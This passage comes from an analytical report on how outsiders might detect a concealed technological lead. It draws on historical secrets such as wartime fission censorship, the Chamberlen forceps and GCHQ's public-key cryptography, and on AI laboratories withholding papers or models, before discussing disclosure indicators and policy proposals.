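Some of the loss happens before release, because making a program also involves deciding what it should do, reviewing the code, fitting it into the existing system and fixing what breaks. If coding takes 36% of the work on a release and AI increases coding speed by 180%, to 2.8 times the original, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 77% of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. This is an illustration rather than a finding of the study, and the 180% is an upper figure that may not apply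 to the same developers as the 30%. But it shows that a large gain in coding is compatible with a small gain in releases.

Some of the increase in coding activity may also be work that adds nothing for users. A developer with an AI assistant might save changes more often, try several versions and discard most of them, or produce long code that colleagues have to shorten. An outsider who saw only the coding activity would mistake all of this for progress.

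The rest of the gain disappears after release. People have limited time for new software, and finishing a weather app in a week instead of a month doesn't attract more users to it. If 13 apps compete for an audience that 10 used to share, the average app gets fewer downloads. Some of the extra releases may also be small updates or programs that very few people want.

Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, collected charts of new phone apps, computer games and website registrations and found no sign of a surge by the summer of 2025, more than two years after AI coding assistants became popular. In January 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from the research company Sensor Tower showing that the number of new iPhone apps had barely grown for three years but was up about 60% in December 2025 on a year earlier. The firm invests in AI coding companies and so has an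 interest in this story, but a rise that sharp after three flat years is unlikely to be chance.

An increase in apps is weak evidence of who is ahead, because the apps come from thousands of developers using coding tools that anyone can buy. App stores list the developer but not the AI that wrote the code. A laboratory that kept the best coding model for itself might release no apps.

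## Cases of advances held back, and what gave them away

Outsiders can at least check whether a laboratory that publishes nothing used to publish more. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, had disappeared from Western journals, and he concluded that someone was secretly building an atomic bomb. He was right, but there were also possible innocent explanations for the missing papers, and the Soviet government had already learned more from its spies.

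### How physicists stopped publishing

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart shows how hard the silence was to arrange. In early 1939 several groups were trying to find out whether fission releases neutrons, which could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the results from Nazi Germany. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington all agreed to the plan.

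Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join such a pact because they doubted that everyone would keep to it, and because they needed credit for publishing their discoveries first to raise money for nuclear power research. An American press release had also wrongly claimed that the Washington group had already observed the crucial neutrons. On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. In the hoarding model, a leader gains by keeping quiet while others publish, but Joliot's group expected silence to cost them funding.

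The physicists succeeded in keeping a result secret a year later, after war had broken out in Europe. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy absurd, but a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

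In June 1940 an American paper on the element neptunium drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He told them he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Researchers in California discovered plutonium that December and kept the details out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021). APS News (2024) describes the letters in which the editor of *Physical Review* sent the withheld papers to be published in 1946.

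No government took part in this censorship, and President Roosevelt didn't approve serious work on a bomb until October 1941. For more than a year, the silence was a sign that physicists were worried about a bomb rather than that anyone was building one.

### What Flerov saw and what Moscow already knew

Flerov had co-discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without being hit by a neutron. While serving with the air force near Voronezh, he visited a university library to see how foreign colleagues had responded to his discovery. *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts that everyone he knew to be working on fission had disappeared from the literature. He sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear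 whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported that American scientific journals were practising "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The smaller journal suggests that part of what Flerov saw had an innocent explanation, since physicists in many fields had left their usual research for war work.

Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing on fission. According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union suspended nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were needed for the war. An American who read Soviet journals early in 1942 and, like Flerov, took missing papers as a sign of secret work might have inferred a bomb project when the research had almost stopped.

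Suppose, as a rough estimate, that fission papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if the Americans were building a bomb, and a 45% chance if they had only moved their physicists to radar and other war work. The disappearance of the papers then doubles the odds of a bomb project. Someone who had put the chance of a project at 20% should raise it to 33%, which is enough to justify investigating further but not building a bomb of one's own. Flerov's evidence was somewhat better, because he looked for papers by particular people, not just for a drop in the number of papers.

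Moscow's spies supplied far more detail, and earlier. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the first confirmation that Britain had decided to build a bomb came from a Soviet agent in London in September 1941. The following month Moscow received a secret British report, which the historian David Holloway describes in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). According to the report, about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, which would take roughly two to three years to build.

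The Soviet leadership did nothing with the report for months. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the material was too good to be true. Stalin ordered research on a uranium bomb in September 1942, after other information arrived about German work. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944), written by the Soviet security chief, also mentions important intelligence on American uranium work from 1942 and 1943.

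The spies therefore probably mattered more than Flerov. According to The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether his letter alone would have made any difference. However, Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a recollection by Kurchatov's assistant Igor Golovin that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The recollection is third-hand, and Golovin was crediting his own colleagues.

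Silence was harder to fake than the spies' reports. An enemy could plant a false document through a single double agent, but faking a silence would require dozens of physicists to stop publishing. Beria could have used the missing papers to check whether his agents were honest, though he doesn't seem to have done so.

Secrecy about the stolen information also misled people inside the Soviet project. Kurchatov could read the intelligence reports but couldn't tell most of his colleagues about them. They admired his scientific intuition, when often he simply knew what the British and Americans had done. Many learned about the reports only when the Soviet Union was collapsing. An AI laboratory might be just as hard to judge, even for some of its staff, if its managers presented the AI's ideas as their own.

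Western intelligence agencies used different clues to follow the Soviet bomb project. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes a report, four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, that the German Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow. Hertz had discovered a way of separating isotopes, a step in making bomb material. The Soviet Union didn't announce its first bomb test in August 1949, but President Truman revealed it three weeks later. Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have remained secret if the Americans hadn't finished their long-range detection system just in time. A new training method for AI leaves nothing comparable to the radioactive debris that other countries can collect after a nuclear explosion.

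### Secret use for profit or advantage

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors and midwives in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than a century while earning a living from them. One of the family, probably Peter Chamberlen the elder, devised the instrument around 1600. With forceps, a doctor could often save a baby stuck in the birth canal. Other practitioners often had to use hooks, which killed the child. The family reportedly brought the forceps to births in a closed box and kept them out of sight.

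The Chamberlen family kept their obstetric forceps secret but told people they had a better way to handle difficult births. In a book he translated in the 1670s, Hugh Chamberlen wrote that his family could deliver babies in such cases without hooks. He apologised for not explaining how, saying that publishing the method would harm his relatives' business. He had already tried to sell it in Paris in 1670, but the sale fell through when he failed an extremely difficult case that a French obstetrician gave him as a test. Other practitioners described forceps in print in the 1730s. The Chamberlens' own instruments were found only in 1813, under the floor of a house in Essex that had belonged to the family.

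The secret lasted because very few people needed to know it and because the family sold a service, whose result a patient could judge without seeing the tool. The boasting also fits Anton and Yao's idea that an innovator may want others to know it has an advantage.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept an invention secret but gained little from it. James Ellis argued in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This is the idea behind public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

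Nobody outside the intelligence agencies seems to have suspected anything. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method like Cocks's in 1977, and their university later got a US patent on it. GCHQ did not admit until 1997 that it had been first. By most accounts, the agency made little use of the discovery in the 1970s, partly because computers were too slow.

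GCHQ's lead lasted three or four years, until outsiders made the same discoveries, but it stayed secret for more than twenty years. During that time the public record credited the inventions entirely to Americans, so a count of papers and patents would have ranked GCHQ last in a field it had led.

Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home involved far more people and failed much sooner. In the eighteenth century Parliament made it an offence to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had similar machines working in Rhode Island, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in England.

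Other people smuggled out machines or parts. The mills also needed thousands of workers who understood the machines, and any of them could leave. Parliament gradually gave up, repealing the restrictions on skilled workers in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Britain remained the leading textile producer for decades after Slater left, so losing the secret didn't immediately end its lead.

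### An accusation of slow release

A company can also delay an invention without hiding it. Thousands of patients accuse Gilead, an American drug company, of doing this with an HIV medicine. Gilead has sold tenofovir disoproxil fumarate since 2001. It also had a newer compound, tenofovir alafenamide, which delivers the same active substance to cells at a lower dose and causes less damage to kidneys and bones. Gilead stopped developing the newer compound in 2004, resumed work around 2010 and won approval for the first pill containing it in November 2015, about two years before generic versions of the older drug could enter the American market.

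About 24,000 people who took the older drug have sued in California. They allege that Gilead knew the newer compound was safer but held it back so it could sell the older drug for as long as possible, then move patients to a drug with fresh patents. Gilead denies this and says its early results didn't show enough of an advantage over the older drug to justify continuing development. It also argues that the older drug was safe and effective, and that companies would do less research if courts could punish them for not developing an alternative.

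In January 2024 a California appeal court allowed the negligence claim to go ahead. It held that the patients didn't have to prove the older drug was defective, because a manufacturer's duty of care can extend to its decision about a safer alternative. The court rejected a separate claim of fraudulent concealment. In May the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the negligence decision. Neither court's decision settled whether the allegation is true.

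Gilead announced in 2004 that it was dropping the compound, so anyone who followed the company could have known the drug existed. The dispute is about why Gilead dropped it. Drug companies often abandon promising compounds, usually for good reasons, and a deliberate delay would look the same in a trial registry. The patients' lawyers could obtain internal documents through the courts, but only after people had taken the older drug for years.

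### Publication and release at AI laboratories

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The changes included a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers thought the company wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

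An embargo like this would interrupt publication only temporarily. If a laboratory had 60 strategic papers ready each year and, starting in January, held each one for six months, it would publish 30 that year and 60 in every later year. In the report's formula, the embargo lengthens the recording delay but doesn't change the disclosure share. A stricter review, however, could keep some papers from ever being published. An outsider couldn't tell the two effects apart until the embargo period had passed.

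Anthropic restricted access to a model rather than papers about it. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that defenders needed time to fix their systems before such abilities became widespread. Fortune had already revealed the model's existence in late March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could open.

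Some delay between building a model and selling it is normal. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed in 2025, without giving data, that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected the delay to grow once companies had AI that could match the best people at every mental task, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown.

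Kokotajlo measured the time until a company announces a capability, but the internal–public gap lasts until other people can use it, which can be much later. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, less than a week after its system started on the problem, if the reported working times are right. Outsiders still couldn't use the model when the company released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, so the gap in access was at least four weeks. Nobody outside the company knows how long the model had existed before September.

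Outsiders today can sometimes set a minimum for the gap between an unreleased model and the public ones, based on a leak, an announcement or a result that no public model could have produced. They can't calculate an average gap from such cases, because companies are most likely to mention an unreleased model when it has done something impressive.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much better the hidden model is. If AI research sped up, a company could honestly say that it was releasing models as promptly as ever while the public fell further behind.

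### Holding back for safety or for advantage

Szilard's experience shows how easily outsiders can misread the motive for secrecy. In the 1930s he patented his ideas about chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, because he feared the consequences if others used them. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram that called Joliot's experiments secret, and assumed that Joliot was just being careful, as scientists ordinarily are, not to be beaten to the next result.

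Observers of AI companies face the same problem. A company that delays releasing a model because it could help criminals also keeps it from competitors, and may go on using it for its own research. Its managers may sincerely have both motives. The details that could justify the delay, such as what the model can do to a bank's computers, are often too dangerous to publish, so outsiders have to trust the company's explanation.

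A company's behaviour can suggest whether it is holding back a model for safety or for commercial advantage. A company mainly concerned with safety has reason to let independent experts test the model, to say what would have to change before release, and to restrict its own use of the model. It has no safety reason to hide a harmless result, such as a better battery. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several large technology companies, including some competitors, which would be an odd way to protect a commercial lead. But limited access also suits a company that is short of computing power or afraid that competitors will train their own models on the model's answers, so the choice of partners isn't conclusive.

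People who care about safety also disagree about what it requires. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race between developers. He now thinks they will race about as hard anyway, and that secrecy mainly prevents the public and other scientists from checking a small group's decisions. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A company that keeps its best model secret might likewise hide it from its own government while foreign spies learn about it.

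### The cases compared

| Case | What was hidden | For how long | Holder's benefit | What ended the secret or aroused suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlen forceps | Design of the instrument | More than 100 years | Fees for difficult births | The family boasted of a secret method, and others later described forceps in print |
| British spinning machines | Designs and working knowledge | About 20 years from America | A lead in cheap yarn | Skilled workers emigrated |
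| GCHQ cryptography | Methods of encryption | 3–4 years until rediscovery, over 20 until GCHQ admitted it | Apparently little | Independent discovery, then GCHQ's own statement |
| American fission research | Results on carbon, plutonium and reactors | 1940 to 1945–46 | Germany pursued a less practical reactor | Missing papers, spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |
| First Soviet bomb test | That it had taken place | Three weeks | Very little | American detection equipment |
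| Gilead's newer HIV drug | Allegedly, the reason for the delay | 2004 to about 2010 | Allegedly, longer sales under patent | Patients' lawsuits |
| Google DeepMind papers | Research on generative AI | Reportedly six months | Competitors learn of it later | Researchers talked to a newspaper |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model, and then access to it | Unknown before the leak in March 2026 | Possibly a research lead | A draft left in an open data store |

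Most of these secrets came out because people emigrated, spied, talked to reporters or made the same discovery. No burst of patents, papers or products revealed the lead in any of these cases. This suggests that outsiders should pay at least as much attention to where a laboratory's researchers go as to what it publishes.

### The secrets that nobody has found

The table can't show how often concealment succeeds, because it includes only secrets that came out. If GCHQ had said nothing in 1997, historians would probably still date the first public-key method to 1976 and would have no reason to look for an earlier one.

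The known cases can be misleading. Suppose organisations start keeping 100 secrets in the same year. Fifty are leaky, each with a 10% chance of coming out in any year, while the other 50 are well kept, each with a 0.5% chance.

| After 30 years | Leaky secrets | Well-kept secrets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 48 | 7 | 55 |
| Still hidden | 2 | 43 | 45 |

Half of all the secrets were well kept, and most of those are still hidden. A historian who studied only the 55 exposed secrets would find that 87% of them had been leaky, and might wrongly conclude that secrets rarely last.

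The cases in this section are probably biased in other ways too. Writers remember the Chamberlens because their secret lasted so long, and forget the many tradesmen whose secrets leaked quickly. The atomic bomb is famous because the United States used it in war, so the secret was bound to come out once the bomb worked. But a company that uses a secret process to make cheaper plastic may never do anything that draws attention to the process.

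The sample shows that advances can be concealed and what tends to expose them, but it can't be used to estimate a laboratory's chance of hiding its research lead for, say, five years. That would require a list of secrets drawn up before anyone knew which would leak. A government could in principle compile one from its classified files, including its patent secrecy orders, but it would learn little from them about how well private companies keep secrets.

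### Indicators that don't depend on published inventions

A leader can keep its inventions out of public records, so Toner and colleagues propose measuring what happens inside AI companies instead. They list seven signs of how far AI has taken over AI research and mark those that seem especially easy to collect now or especially valuable.

| Sign inside a company | Especially easy to collect | Especially valuable |
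|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and released models | Yes | – |
| Measured pace of AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks that AI does | – | Yes |
| How the company divides its research spending | – | – |
| Which kinds of researchers it hires or lays off | – | – |
| Which tasks still need people | – | – |

Toner and colleagues don't explain why the gap lacks a mark for value, but an obvious limitation is that it measures only how much a company is keeping to itself. A company that releases every model immediately has no gap, even if its AI is far better than anyone else's. Another might hold back a mediocre model for a year because it has too few computers to serve customers. The gap therefore has to be combined with some measure of how good the internal model is.

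The pace of research is closer to what outsiders want to know. One way to measure it is to track how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods needed 900 units and this year's need 300, the company's research has made training three times as efficient. If next year's need only 30, the yearly improvement will have risen from threefold to tenfold. An outsider with these figures would see the acceleration even if the company had published no papers and filed no patents. However, the figures cover only AI research and wouldn't reveal a sudden advance in chemistry or medicine.

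Spending and hiring can also offer clues. If a company devotes most of its experimental computing power to experiments designed by AI, its managers presumably trust the AI's judgement. If it stops hiring junior engineers but still looks for senior scientists, it may expect AI to take over the engineering soon. Hiring could change too late to serve as a warning, though, since AI might take over the real work from researchers well before the company dismissed them.

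All seven signs depend on information that companies own and currently release voluntarily and selectively, sometimes to attract investors. Toner and colleagues suggest two levels of disclosure: detailed figures for the government and a more general report for the public. American companies already work voluntarily with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the government could also require information under existing laws such as the Defense Production Act.

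Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were fairly willing to share information informally. Strict rules for compulsory disclosure might put lawyers in charge of what each company says, and the fixed list of required figures could become outdated. But voluntary disclosure is a worse way to detect a hidden lead, because companies have more reason to stay silent when they have more to hide.

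Kokotajlo's proposals would let outsiders check what companies say. Once a company's AI reached an agreed score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every important measure. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model it was still using internally. They could test the model themselves, which would leave little room for a gap between the company's internal and public AI. But the proposals would still rely on the company to report truthfully that it had reached the score, and they wouldn't catch a model it didn't declare.

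Employees might reveal such a model, but most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and keeping an excellent AI secret is generally legal. Toner and colleagues therefore favour protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. For foreign companies that share nothing, they suggest governments consider using intelligence agencies.
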